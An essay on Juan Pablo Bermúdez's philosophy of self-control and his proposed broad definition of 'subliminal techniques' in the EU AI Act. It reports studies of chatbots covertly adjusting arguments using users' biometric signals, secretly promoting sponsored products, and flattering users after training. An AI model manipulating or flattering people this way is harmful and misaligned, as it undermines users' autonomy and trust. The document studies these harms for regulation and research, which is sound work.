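# Juan Pablo Bermúdez on AI manipulation and "subliminal techniques" in the EU AI Act

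## Bermúdez's work on self-control and attention, and the ban he set out to interpret

Juan Pablo Bermúdez is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who studies how people control what they do, and how technology helps or hinders them. In 2023 he and six co-authors examined which AI systems a European ban on "subliminal techniques" would cover. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The draft banned AI systems that use such techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, but it did not define "subliminal techniques", and the term had no settled meaning in earlier EU law.

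Cognitive scientists usually reserve "subliminal" for a stimulus that affects people's behaviour without their knowing they perceived it. On that reading the ban would cover very little, because most of the online influence that worries ethicists uses stimuli people consciously perceive. A very loose reading could burden any company whose software affects people's choices. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) proposed that a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on them. Part of their case rests on a view of how people govern their own conduct, a subject Bermúdez had been working on for years.

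Bermúdez took his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Toronto in 2016 and was an assistant professor at the Universidad Externado in Bogotá, according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Juan Bermudez*, a profile from a research stay in Pittsburgh. He wrote the 2023 paper at Imperial College London, in a school of design engineering. He is now a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Southampton, whose profile page, *Dr Juan-Pablo Bermúdez*, also lists him as leader of Self-Control in Context, a project dated 2022 to 2025. The project was meant to test whether poverty makes temptations stronger or leads people to swap distant goals for nearer ones. Daily Nous' *Philosopher-Led Project Studies Self-Control & Poverty in the Global South* describes a plan to study richer and poorer people in Colombian cities with $300,000 from the John Templeton Foundation.

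### Attention and the marshmallow experiment

In *Social Media and Self-Control*, Bermúdez (2017) asked whether social media weaken people's control over their own lives. He began with a famous experiment in which psychologists put a child of about four and a half in a bare room with one marshmallow. The child could eat it at once or wait, typically for fifteen minutes, and get two. Years later, the children who had waited tended to have better school results, steadier emotional lives and lower body mass.

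The children who held out managed to keep their minds on something else. Some closed their eyes, and others imagined being in another place. Bermúdez concluded that self-control depends heavily on controlling one's attention. He defines self-control as selecting which of one's desires and intentions to act on, and then following through despite distraction.

He then distinguished two ways that something can get a person's attention. In attentional control, the person's own goal determines what seems relevant, while in attentional capture something external does, such as a fire alarm or someone calling their name. Too much of either is a fault. Patients with utilization behaviour, a neurological condition, are near the extreme of capture. One may drink the doctor's coffee because the cup is there, then give the sensible explanation that she was thirsty. At the other extreme are the people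 in a well-known experiment who were so busy counting basketball passes that they missed someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Good attention lies between these extremes, an idea Bermúdez takes from Aristotle, and most people err on the side of distraction. Working memory handles demanding tasks one at a time, so multitasking is really switching between tasks, and each switch impairs performance.

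Social media offer an endless supply of things to switch to. Bermúdez calls people who worry about this "new Platonists", after Plato's complaint that writing would ruin the memory, though he grants that the complaint looks mistaken in hindsight. The studies available to him mostly supported the worry. Heavy users of social media, especially those who used it while studying, did worse academically and were worse at filtering out irrelevant material. In one study, people who had browsed Facebook for five minutes were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack than people who had browsed CNN's website, and they gave up sooner on a hard task. This held only for people with close ties to most of their Facebook contacts.

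Even so, Bermúdez declined to conclude that social media cause distraction. Lack of sleep might produce both heavy use and weak self-control, or people who already struggle to direct their attention might end up using Facebook more. There was also no good evidence that people had become more distractible over time. He traced the popular statistic that the human attention span had fallen below a goldfish's to a website whose sources did not check out. His caution about cause applies more to the surveys than to the Facebook study, which compared groups browsing different sites. If the researchers assigned people to those groups at random, the result is evidence about cause, but only for the minutes after browsing, not for the effects over years that people fear.

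Bermúdez still sided with those who worry about social media. A defender of social media can reply that broad, fast-moving attention may make new skills possible, much as the printed book did. Bermúdez considered that reply seriously but rejected it, because learning a skill is slow and takes sustained control of attention, especially when there are more distractions. His argument relies on the disputed view that even top performers must keep directing their attention deliberately. It also addresses only the harm distraction would do, and leaves open whether social media cause distraction.

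Later studies have weakened much of the evidence from the marshmallow follow-ups. In 2018 Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan published a replication with about 900 children, a far more varied group than the original one from Stanford University's nursery school. Waiting longer at age four still went with higher achievement at fifteen, but the link was half as strong as in the original studies. It shrank by a further two-thirds once the researchers controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and home environment. Links with later behaviour were smaller and rarely reached statistical significance. Another team surveyed 113 of the original children in their late forties and found that their waiting times did not predict measures such as wealth and education. These results make it hard to maintain the chapter's opening claim that the test picks out a capacity that shapes a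 whole life. But neither study tested the claim Bermúdez needed most, which is about what children do with their attention while they wait.

### Self-control as a skill

Bermúdez returned to these waiting times in *The skill of self-control* (2021). Children told to think of the marshmallow as a fluffy cloud waited thirteen minutes on average, while those told to think about how sweet and chewy it was waited less than five. If a simple instruction makes that much difference, resisting temptation depends partly on picking a good strategy, checking whether it works and trying another if it does not.

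Bermúdez gives the example of Tom, who is saving for a house and has stopped in front of a discounted Burgundy. Tom's intention to save money is abstract and does not specify what to do in the wine aisle. He tries imagining the door of his new home, then studying his shopping list, and finally phones his husband, who tells him not to buy the bottle. The guidance problem, as Bermúdez calls it, is how a general intention produces control that is specific enough to fit the situation and adapts as the situation changes.

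The philosopher Chandra Sripada proposes that processes below the level of conscious experience estimate the value of each available strategy, weighing its likely benefits against the effort it takes, and select the best. Bermúdez accepts that such calculations occur but objects that Sripada's account leaves the person with too little to do. The person would be like a passenger in a fully autonomous car, who picks the destination but has no say over speed or braking.

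To give the person more of a role, he borrowed a model from research on bodily skills such as driving. The top level is a general intention, such as getting the second marshmallow. The next is a more specific intention about how to do that here and now, which he calls a mixed-format intention because it can contain images and feelings as well as words. Automatic processes at the lower levels then carry it out and monitor how it is going. People form mixed-format intentions through a quick sort of reasoning, which he compares to placing a sofa in an empty room by picturing it in one spot and then another instead of measuring. Information also travels upwards, so when a strategy is becoming demanding, the person feels mental effort and can take that feeling as a reason to switch.

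If this is right, people who form their intentions differently should differ in self-control, and there is evidence that they do. Bermúdez cites reviews of many studies which found that planning when, where and how to act helps people exercise more, quit smoking and eat better. People who pursue a goal because they want to, rather than because they feel they have to, also report less temptation to give up. He admits that this second finding does not show anyone reframing their motives on purpose. The first finding is also weaker support than it looks, because a detailed plan would give automatic processes more to work with, so Sripada could welcome the result.

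Bermúdez calls the skill of resisting temptation self-effacing because, on this model, people who become good at it tend to stop needing it. Someone who has often struggled in the wine aisle learns to anticipate the struggle and takes another route through the shop. Avoiding temptation takes less effort than fighting it, and a settled habit takes even less.

### Temptation and apathy

Studies of everyday life fit this picture. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017), in *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, found that people who felt tempted less often were better at reaching their goals, while effortful resistance made no difference. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, argue that an account of self-control must also cover knowing when giving in to a desire does no harm. Yet people with more self-control do tend to be healthier and wealthier, and if struggling against temptation doesn't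 explain this, something else must.

Bermúdez, Berthelette and colleagues (2024) argue in *Temptation and Apathy* that philosophers have focused on temptation and overlooked a second problem, apathy. In temptation, what a person most wants to do at the time is something they believe would break a commitment. In apathy, the person knows what their commitment requires but has too little motivation to do it, and would have too little even if nothing else appealed to them. Their example is Sanjay, who has promised himself to exercise today. There is nothing good on television and he isn't tired, but he doesn't get started.

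The authors answer the objection that Sanjay is tempted to skip his workout by comparing him with Annemarie, who has resolved to cross a glass bridge over a 500-metre drop and freezes at the edge. Strong fear pushes her to reconsider a decision she had already made. Sanjay feels no such push. He keeps dithering about whether to run or go to the gym, and at what time, and so never begins. The two failures can look alike from the outside, and the distinction depends on whether the patterns of thought behind them really differ. It has some support from psychiatric research, which shows that apathetic people respond less to rewards and are more put off by effort.

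Bermúdez and colleagues also asked 25 people recruited online what they would do in situations of each kind, with five suggestions per story. For apathy, people mostly proposed changing their own thinking, for instance by breaking a task into smaller pieces. For temptation, they more often proposed changing their surroundings, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Their most common suggestion was to remove the tempting thing. The analysis appears to count each suggestion separately, which overstates the strength of evidence from 25 people, and what people recommend may not be what works. Bermúdez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly tested their larger proposal that building up weak motivation explains much of the benefit of self-control.

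The part of this work that is unaffected by these doubts matters for the law. If people cope with temptation largely by arranging their surroundings, they are vulnerable when someone else arranges those surroundings, as on a website or in an app.

### The draft ban

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, then had to negotiate the final text. Briefings that accompanied the proposal described a hypothetical case in which an inaudible sound in a lorry's cab pushes the driver to keep going for longer than is safe.

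Bermúdez and colleagues worked from the Council's late 2022 version of the Act. Its Article 5(1)(a) prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". The ban applied only if the system had the aim or effect of "materially distorting a person's behavior", and the distortion caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. The Commission's text had covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, so the Council's mention of effects extended the ban to systems that weren't designed to manipulate. The draft set fines of up to €30 million or 6% of yearly worldwide turnover for companies that broke the ban. The wording changed again before the law was enacted in 2024.

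Recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the head of an EU law, give the lawmakers' reasons. They are not binding as the articles are, but judges can use them to interpret an unclear article. The draft AI Act did not define "subliminal techniques", so the term's meaning depended heavily on Recital 16. The recital mentioned sounds and images that people cannot perceive, but it also included "other subliminal techniques" that impair a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choices. Autonomy is the ability to live and act by one's own values and beliefs. Bermúdez and colleagues divide it into having authentic values and being able to guide one's actions by them.

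Lawmakers meant the ban to stop manipulation, which is influence on people's beliefs, values, decisions or behaviour by illegitimate means. Much of the influence people meet online is harder to classify. A nudge, for instance, steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or altering incentives much. Some nudges are harmless, and some work even on people who have noticed them. The recital could cover the latter, since it extended to techniques that people, "even if aware", are "not able to control or resist". Someone who notices an influence and gives in anyway has the same sort of trouble as Tom had with the Burgundy, and calling that influence subliminal stretches the word well beyond its use in the laboratory.

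## What counts as a subliminal technique

Bermúdez and Rune Nyrup, then an independent researcher, led the investigation and drafting of *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, which appeared in the proceedings of an engineering ethics conference held in West Lafayette, Indiana, in May 2023. Huawei Technologies, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, funded the work. A technology company has an interest in how widely regulators read a ban with such large fines, and one of the paper's stated aims is to avoid burdening industry too heavily. Still, the paper's definition is far wider than the one psychologists use, which would be an odd result if the sponsor had wanted a weak ban.

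The paper offers designers ethical guidance and doesn't claim to settle what the law requires. Most earlier commentators wanted lawmakers to drop the term "subliminal techniques" or define it. Bermúdez and colleagues instead accepted the draft's wording and asked how a design team with high ethical ambitions should interpret it. They add that a company could document its use of their definition as evidence of due diligence, so the advice may have some legal use, though following it doesn't guarantee compliance.

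### Stimuli below the threshold of awareness

Stimuli vary in intensity, as when one sound is louder than another or one image stays on a screen longer. Bermúdez and colleagues borrow two thresholds of intensity from the psychologists Mary Still and Jeremiah Still. Above the objective threshold, a stimulus is strong enough to affect what a person does. Above the subjective threshold, the person is aware of having perceived it. A subliminal stimulus lies between the two. To find one, researchers ask people whether they noticed anything and compare their behaviour with that of people who received no stimulus. If people who noticed nothing still behave differently, that is evidence of a subliminal effect.

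Under the resulting Narrow Definition, a subliminal technique aims to influence a person's behaviour through a stimulus they remain unaware of. In a 2012 study, Andreas Riener recorded a car's energy use and passed the information to drivers through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. People drove more economically on the routes with vibrations, including those who said they hadn't been aware of them. Such feedback takes up none of the driver's attention, but a driver who doesn't know about the vibrations can't decide to ignore them.

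The European Commission's lorry example describes a sinister use of inaudible sound, in which AI would find the frequency that worked best. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought the example bordered on the fantastical.

Bermúdez and colleagues agree that the ban should cover such cases, but they think it should also cover others. Recital 16 of the draft mentions techniques that people notice and still can't resist, so it is hard to read its phrase "other subliminal techniques" as meaning imperceptible smells or vibrations.

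Research on subliminal stimuli raises another problem for the Narrow Definition. If these stimuli affect behaviour at all, the effects are much weaker than most people assume. They tend to vanish within a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions that the person already intended. A vibration might influence a driver who wants to save fuel, but it is much less likely to influence a tired driver who wants to stop. A vibration that is obvious to one person can also be imperceptible to another, or to the same person later in the day. Researchers often rely on people to report whether they noticed a stimulus, but some people say they did only if they are sure.

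Public fear of subliminal messages has never depended much on evidence. Grady, in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, traces it to a 1957 hoax in which James Vicary claimed that a message hidden in a film had raised popcorn sales by 57%. Weak evidence still turns up in work on AI. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) criticises a recent article on AI negotiators for relying on a famous 1996 study of unconscious priming. These examples suggest that a ban on subliminal stimuli alone would prohibit very little that works, though they don't prove that "subliminal" means something wider in the AI Act.

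### Influence in plain sight

Bermúdez and colleagues mainly fault the Narrow Definition for missing four kinds of AI influence, one of which is advertising tailored to personality. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published experiments that showed Facebook users different adverts for the same make-up retailer. People classed by software as extraverts saw the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and introverts saw "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Matching adverts to personality led to 50% more purchases. Other researchers questioned the result, partly because Facebook's own software helps decide who sees an advert, so the groups may have differed in more than personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a later study, tested adverts written by AI. After seeing an iPhone advert aimed at extraverts, people said they would pay about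 $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion, but the study's figure doesn't reflect actual spending.

Search engines can influence people through the order of their results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* reported in 2015 that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it. The researchers' preferred measure, which *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* explains, is the percentage growth in the number of people who favour the promoted candidate, so if 50 voters in 100 favour her at the start, a 20% shift adds ten. AlgorithmWatch's *Watching the watchers* objected that the original researchers had added up the effects for all candidates instead of averaging them. It put the individual effects in the most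 realistic experiment at 2 to 4%, which could still decide a close election. The 2015 experiments didn't involve AI, but Bermúdez and colleagues suggest that AI could strengthen the effect by finding undecided voters and choosing the bias that works best on them.

Their other two examples are digital nudges and recommender systems. An ordinary nudge, such as a cookie banner with one option already ticked, is the same for everyone, while AI can vary a nudge by person and by moment. Recommender systems pick whatever is most likely to keep people watching or buying. When people do keep watching or buying, it can mean that the system is feeding their outrage or envy, though companies often treat it as a sign that users are getting what they want. The system may even change what people want.

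People consciously see all four. What they often miss is how these things influence them.

### The Broad Definition

Bermúdez and colleagues set four requirements for a better definition. It should be consistent with the legal text, cover all or most of the ethical concerns behind that text, avoid excessive burdens on companies, and give designers practical guidance. The second and third tend to conflict, because a definition broad enough to cover every harmful technique can easily cover harmless ones too, which adds to the burden on companies.

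Their Broad Definition says that a subliminal technique aims to influence a person's behaviour while the person is likely to remain unaware of at least one of the following:

1. the attempt to influence them
2. how the influence works
3. the effects of the attempt on their decisions, or on how they form values and beliefs

The reasoning is that people who are unaware of any one of these are less able to notice and correct an influence that goes against their own values. Someone looking at a personality-targeted advert may know that it is meant to sell make-up, and may even feel its influence, without knowing that software chose the words to suit her personality. That lack of awareness meets clause 2, which is enough to make the technique subliminal.

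*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of clause 2. In its experiment, 24 people talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset. People could tell that it disagreed with them, but they didn't know it was using these signals to adjust its arguments. They rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across the whole study, including conversations after the researchers had revealed the sensing, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without. The sample is small, and the chatbot with signals also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, which may explain some of the difference.

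### Uber's message to its drivers

Bermúdez and colleagues also sketch a decision procedure for designers. They don't apply it to a full example, but one of their examples of a digital nudge is a good test. Uber has shown messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings" to drivers who might otherwise have finished their shift. The arbitrary target makes stopping feel like a loss, and people usually work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

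Designers first ask whether the system influences people's decisions in a predictable way. Uber's message does, since that is its purpose. They then check each of the three clauses. Many drivers will realise that Uber wants them to keep driving, so clause 1 may not apply. Fewer will know that the target is arbitrary or why being close to it motivates them so much, so clause 2 probably applies. Clause 3 applies to any driver who thinks he just felt like taking another fare. Since one clause is enough, the message counts as a subliminal technique.

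The message is a problem only if it also distorts behaviour, meaning that it significantly reduces drivers' ability to form their own values or act on them. A driver who needs $40 today may be glad of the reminder, but another who had decided to go home and sleep may drive on without thinking about it again. If the message regularly has the second effect, the designers must assess the risk of harm to drivers and to anyone a tired driver might hit. If it doesn't, they can use the message but should keep monitoring it, because its effect may change as drivers get used to it.

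The question about distortion is the hardest to answer because Uber would have to know what its drivers wanted before they saw the message. Bermúdez and colleagues leave the details of risk assessment and monitoring to later work.

### Hard cases

Taken literally, clause 2 makes almost all advertising subliminal, because neither the buyer nor the advertiser fully understands how the influence works. Nobody can fully explain, for example, why one jingle sells more soap than another. The definition doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Perhaps knowing that catchy tunes stick in the mind is sufficient. Elsewhere in the paper, Bermúdez and colleagues say that people who influence others should give them the opportunity to understand how, which is a more manageable standard. But the definition depends on whether people are *likely* to remain unaware. A company that published a full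 explanation nobody read would meet the opportunity standard, but its technique would still be subliminal under the definition.

People who are fully aware but cannot resist are a harder case, because Recital 16 explicitly covered them. Bermúdez and colleagues explain that a person can know about the attempt without knowing how it works or what it is doing to them, which is true in many real cases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" only reduced this to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. The shoppers who were warned knew about the promotion,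 but many may not have recognised it in the chatbot's arguments.

This explanation doesn't work for a guilt trip, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses to show that manipulation need not be hidden. The victim may know exactly what is happening, how guilt works on them and what it will make them do, and still give in. None of the three clauses applies. The Broad Definition therefore leaves out something the recital included, and only partly meets the authors' first requirement. Other research suggests that awareness often gives little protection. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites a large experiment on search rankings in which the 8.6% of people who spotted the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. They may have differed from the others in other ways, so this doesn't show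 that noticing the bias made them more susceptible. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for personality-matched political adverts.

Some systems learn to manipulate people even though nobody intends it. The Commission's original draft required intention, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that few sellers would admit to it. The Council solved much of that problem by also mentioning effects, but the Broad Definition partly brings it back by saying that subliminal techniques "aim at" influencing people. A recommender system still counts because its owner aims to keep people watching, even if nobody planned to make them angry.

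It is less clear whether flattery by chatbots counts. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, note that manipulative habits can emerge from training without being a design goal, and they mention a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew because it validated users too much. If nobody was trying to influence anyone, it isn't obvious that there was an "influence attempt". But Bermúdez and colleagues explain a technique as a procedure that predictably produces certain results, and on that reading the flattery could count. Franklin and colleagues, who adopt the Broad Definition, define a system's aims by its behaviour. On their account, a system aims at an outcome if it had other options, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about, and gains from it. This test doesn't require proof of a designer's intent, although outsiders may struggle to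 establish what a system predicts.

### Is the definition too broad?

Bermúdez and colleagues anticipate the objection that their definition is too broad and give three replies. Many AI systems, such as those that compress video or manage a factory's energy use, have nothing to do with people's decisions. A technique must also predictably leave people unaware, so a feature that occasionally confuses someone doesn't count. And the draft Act banned only techniques that distort behaviour harmfully, so companies could still use harmless ones.

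The reply about predictability is weaker than it looks. Bermúdez and colleagues say that users of translation, face recognition and credit approval systems are not predictably unaware of how these influence them, but most people have very little idea how a credit-scoring model works. They also accept that a system falls under the definition if its makers tested many versions of a message to find the most influential one, which describes a lot of ordinary marketing. Their reply about harm is better, and their case depends mostly on it. But it doesn't fully answer a company worried about paperwork, which has to check for distortion and harm before it knows that its technique is allowed.

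Grady, writing in 2022 about the Commission's draft, thought the category was unworkable. He argued that researchers disagree about whether subliminal techniques work and what the term means, and that thresholds of perception vary too much for a general rule. He also argued that the ban would put ordinary persuasion at risk, since a salesperson's body language affects customers who don't notice it. He quotes the legal scholar Rostam Neuwirth, who supports regulation, admitting that it is hard even to conceive of a concrete AI system that uses subliminal techniques. Grady would have required companies to disclose such techniques where possible, and treated systems that used undisclosed ones as high-risk, subject to checks instead of a ban.

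Grady's doubts about whether the techniques work apply mainly to subliminal stimuli, and Bermúdez and colleagues largely agree with him there. Those doubts are a much weaker objection to the Broad Definition now that Salvi and colleagues have found a large effect that most people did not notice. Grady's complaint about vagueness has held up better. Neuwirth and Migliorini, in *Unacceptable Risks in Human-AI Collaboration*, also conclude that the threshold of awareness varies between people and within the same person, and want lawmakers to replace "subliminal" with "transliminal". Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, applies "subliminal" to deepfakes, networks of fake accounts and personality-targeted disinformation. The term can clearly be used broadly, but lawyers could still disagree about what it covers.

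### Measuring unawareness and mental harm

Bermúdez and colleagues name two things that researchers still need. One is a way to measure whether people are unaware in the sense of each clause. Salvi and colleagues came close to this for clause 1. After people had chosen a book, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Only 22.3% of those who had talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any steering, though most of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions, 14.6% reported steering, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book.

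Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to flag manipulative messages during conversations with a chatbot, and 80% flagged none. When given simple warnings at the right moment, people followed 53.7% of manipulative recommendations, down from 71.7%, but they didn't flag more messages or report greater awareness. So flagging may be a poor measure of whether a warning worked. Researchers could also measure how far people's beliefs move, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does to study covert steering. But an honest argument can change beliefs just as much, so this measures influence rather than unawareness.

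Clause 3 is especially hard to measure. The bookshop experiment shows that the chatbot changed many people's choices, but it can't show which shoppers would have picked a sponsored book anyway, so researchers can't tell whether a particular shopper who denies being influenced is wrong.

The other gap concerns mental harm, which Bermúdez and colleagues considered much less developed as a concept than physical harm in law, psychology and philosophy. Neuwirth and Migliorini made the same complaint in 2023 and argued that interference with a person's fundamental rights should itself count as harm. For *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2025), Chandra et al. surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about AI chatbots. They sorted the answers into 19 kinds of AI behaviour, including manipulation, and 21 negative psychological effects, including damage to people's mental health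 and sense of identity. Designers can use these categories to look for problems, but the study relies on people's own accounts, so it can't establish how often chatbots cause these effects.

Mental harm can also build up slowly. Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how a therapy chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months of seemingly insignificant conversations, even if the person always knows they are talking to a machine. A risk assessment that examined each conversation separately could find nothing wrong.

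## Why awareness matters for autonomy

The Broad Definition depends heavily on what people know about the influences on them. Yet victims of a guilt trip may know all about the influence and still give in, and "Sponsored" labels barely helped the shoppers in the bookshop experiment. Bermúdez and his co-authors therefore need to justify giving awareness such a central place, and they base their justification on a model of what it takes to act autonomously.

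### A model of autonomous action

Bermúdez and colleagues base their model on the two parts of autonomy, authenticity and guidance. A person's values and beliefs lose their authenticity when someone distorts the way she forms them. People guide much of what they do by habit, intuition and feeling, without thinking everything through. This still counts as guidance as long as they can check where these are taking them and change course.

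Outside influence can affect a person at three points. It can change their values and beliefs, as indoctrination does, and as biased search rankings or recommender systems may do more mildly. It can leave their values alone but distort their decision, as the authors think personality-targeted adverts and digital nudges do. Or it can compel the action itself, perhaps one day through a device connected to the brain.

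Their argument for awareness runs roughly as follows:

1. An action is autonomous only if it fits the person's authentic values and she is able to notice and correct it when it doesn't.
2. She can't even try to correct a departure from her values unless she is aware of it.
3. These capacities are already limited. People pick up many beliefs and interests without meaning to, and they are prone to lapses of self-control, slips of habit and planning errors.
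4. People who influence others shouldn't weaken these capacities further. They should therefore give others the chance to learn that they are being influenced, how, and with what effect.

The three things an influencer must let people learn match the three clauses of the Broad Definition.

The first premise risks being circular. The authors count an influence as distorting if it makes people less able to form authentic values, but they also define authentic values partly as those that don't come from distorting influences. Clear cases such as brainwashing can be judged without a sharper test, but one is needed for cases like a recommender system that slowly changes someone's political tastes.

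Plenty of evidence supports the third premise, but the same evidence counts against the remedy. If attention is as scarce as Bermúdez argued in his work on social media, nobody can study an explanation of every advert, ranking and notification they see in a day.

The authors claim only that you must be aware that you are acting against your values before you can try to stop. They grant that this awareness isn't enough for resistance, because you may know and carry on anyway.

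That is consistent with some warnings failing, and the bookshop experiment suggests why they might. In Salvi and colleagues' results, the chatbots' most effective tactics seemed to be adding caveats to unsponsored books and describing them flatly. This is a correlation, since the researchers let the chatbots choose their own tactics. But if these tactics did influence shoppers, a shopper would have to notice faint praise for an unlabelled book, and a "Sponsored" label on other books won't help her do that.

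### Resisting without knowing

The second premise is hard to deny, but it concerns awareness of a departure from one's values, while the conclusion concerns awareness of an influence. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) use two invented cases where this difference matters.

Giovanni, who runs a company, wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the cafeteria, so he gets the cafeteria workers to put them at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and buys it, unaware that anyone is trying to influence him. He seems to have resisted the nudge easily.

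Perhaps Jacob was not tempted and so had nothing to resist. Liliana is on a diet and is tempted. She resists the pudding by reminding herself of her plan or, in another version, by imagining that the pudding is mud. Like Jacob, she doesn't know about Giovanni's scheme.

Resisting a nudge does require awareness if it means intending to defy the nudge, but De Marco and Douglas argue that resistance in this sense wouldn't matter much morally. If a cafeteria puts salad at eye level and a customer who wants chips buys them without difficulty, it is hard to believe that the cafeteria has wronged her because she never had the chance to defy the nudge on purpose. De Marco and Douglas suspect that their argument also threatens the view that hidden nudges always reduce autonomy.

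The best reply is that Jacob and Liliana both start with a firm goal that plainly conflicts with the snacks, so they can notice that they are departing from it without noticing the influence. An undecided voter looking at biased search results has no settled preference for the results to conflict with. And if an influence changes what someone values, she loses the standard she would have used to notice that something was wrong. So the awareness argument is weak for ordinary nudges on people who know what they want, but much stronger for influences on values and beliefs. De Marco and Douglas leave room for this conclusion, since they consider only individual nudges and only one of the possible reasons for transparency.

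They also doubt that transparency generally makes nudges easier to resist. The limited research often finds that nudges work just as well when people know about them. Disclosure could even strengthen a nudge. If an employer enrols staff in a pension by default and explains why, some may take the explanation as good advice and stay in. But an employee who stays because she has considered that advice keeps her autonomy, even if the nudge has become harder to resist. So Bermúdez and his co-authors can accept the finding and still support disclosure.

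### Manipulation in the open

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the popular view that manipulation is always hidden. One of his examples is Zaire, an online marketing expert who is about to turn thirty. She hadn't been thinking about children, but she starts seeing adverts for baby products across the internet. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that its purpose is profit. She does her best to ignore the adverts but still begins to wonder whether she should have children.

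Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence view wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the manipulator. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the view implies that no manipulation took place. It also suggests that victims are partly at fault for not being sharper, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they should regulate the manipulators.

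In Klenk's view, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. He first called this careless influence, but he now calls it the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" made people picture someone lazy instead of a clever schemer.

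Bermúdez and his co-authors can accept much of this, because they need to claim only that hidden influence is a particular threat to autonomy, not that all manipulation is hidden. Their definition also avoids the problem of the lucky buyer, because a technique that usually goes unnoticed is still subliminal when one customer spots it.

Zaire's case is more difficult. They could say that the third clause applies because she knows how the adverts work but can't tell which of her doubts come from them and which come from turning thirty. That is plausible, but if the clause applies to an expert who is actively on her guard, it will apply to almost anyone. Otherwise, they have to admit that her case, like the guilt trip, falls outside the definition.

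Klenk's account handles the Zaire case better, but it would be a poor basis for a ban by itself. He accepts that it covers many well-meaning nudges and parents who coax small children, and that much of this is probably permissible. A regulator would still need a separate theory to identify the harmful cases, and evidence of what the influencer cared about.

### When the user asks for help

The 2023 argument assumes that somebody is trying to influence somebody else. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) considers people who turn to AI for help with their own decisions, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. In these cases, there may be nobody trying to manipulate them. The paper focuses on domain-specific autonomy, the ability to govern oneself within one area of skill. This requires authenticity, as before, and competence, which includes abilities such as memory, planning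 and self-control.

Competence includes knowing when to trust one's tools. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding their breath during an MRI scan, and pauses it because the image will be inaccurate. AI systems rarely give such signs. An image classifier may have learned to rely on colour and mistake another bright yellow object for a banana, and it can report high confidence in an answer that is wildly wrong. Without warning signs, some users carry on when they should stop and think, while others distrust everything the system produces and lose the benefit of its good advice.

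The 2023 argument applies here too, except that what the doctor is unaware of is the machine's mistake. She wants to treat her patients well, and if the mistake leads her away from that aim, she can't correct course unless something alerts her to it.

Competence can also decline over time. The authors cite research in which finance professionals reported knowing less about their customers and procedures as they relied more on AI, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse on audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. In another study, students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the prompts were removed.

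The evidence is uneven, since some of it is self-reported and auditors who use more software may differ in other ways. The authors admit that the student study didn't look at long-term effects, so it may show dependence on help rather than a loss of skill. They also accept that some losses don't matter. Few people miss mental arithmetic, and a programmer who writes worse code alone but better code with an assistant may have made a good trade. They worry about people losing the ability to make important decisions and to control their own values.

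### Values that change unnoticed

People's values change throughout their lives, and usually there is nothing wrong with that. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change is authentic only if the person could, at least in principle, become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her most central commitments. The 2023 model lacked a test of authenticity that doesn't assume we already know which influences distort, and this condition partly provides one.

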